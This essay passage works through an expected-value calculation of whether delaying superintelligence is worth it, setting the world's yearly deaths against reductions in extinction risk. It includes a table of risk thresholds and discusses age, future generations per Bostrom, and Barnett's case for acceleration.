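For people now alive, the comparison is simple. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 82 million lives. About 62 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than

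$$\frac{62\text{ million}}{82\text{ million}} \approx 0.76 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is just the world's yearly death rate. If AI would prevent fewer deaths, the delay has to achieve less.

| Share of all deaths AI would prevent | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay | As a share of a 10% risk | As a share of a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 points | 7.6% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 3.8% | 19% |
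| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.8% | 4% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure, should therefore accept a year's delay if it removes about a thirteenth of that risk. At 2 per cent, the year would need to remove more than a third of the risk, if AI would otherwise prevent every death. Later years of delay may also reduce the risk by less than the first. If the first year cut it by 2 percentage points, the second by 1 and the third by 0.5, only the first two would be justified on the top row's assumptions.

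The sum counts every life equally, but delay affects some people more than others. A person who cared only about their own survival would compare the cut in risk with their own chance of dying that year. In a rich country that chance is about 0.1 per cent at age 20 and about 5 per cent at 80, so the young have far more to gain from waiting.

It also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through space, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. People who give no weight to possible future lives will reject that figure, but giving those lives even a little weight strongly favours delay.

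The sum also leaves out some reasons for speed. Superintelligence might relieve poverty and pain as well as prevent deaths, and it might reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics. But the only risk from AI that the sum counts is extinction. AI could also leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, which would be another reason to wait.

Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation because they expect it to bring cures and abundance. By this calculation, if bringing it forward by a year raised the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, more lives would be lost on average than perfect medicine could save. Even if they showed that automation is inevitable, they would still need to show that hastening it adds less risk than that. Someone who wants a delay would likewise need to show that people would use the extra year well. If careful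 companies waited while a careless one caught up, the risk could rise, and 62 million people would have died in the meantime.
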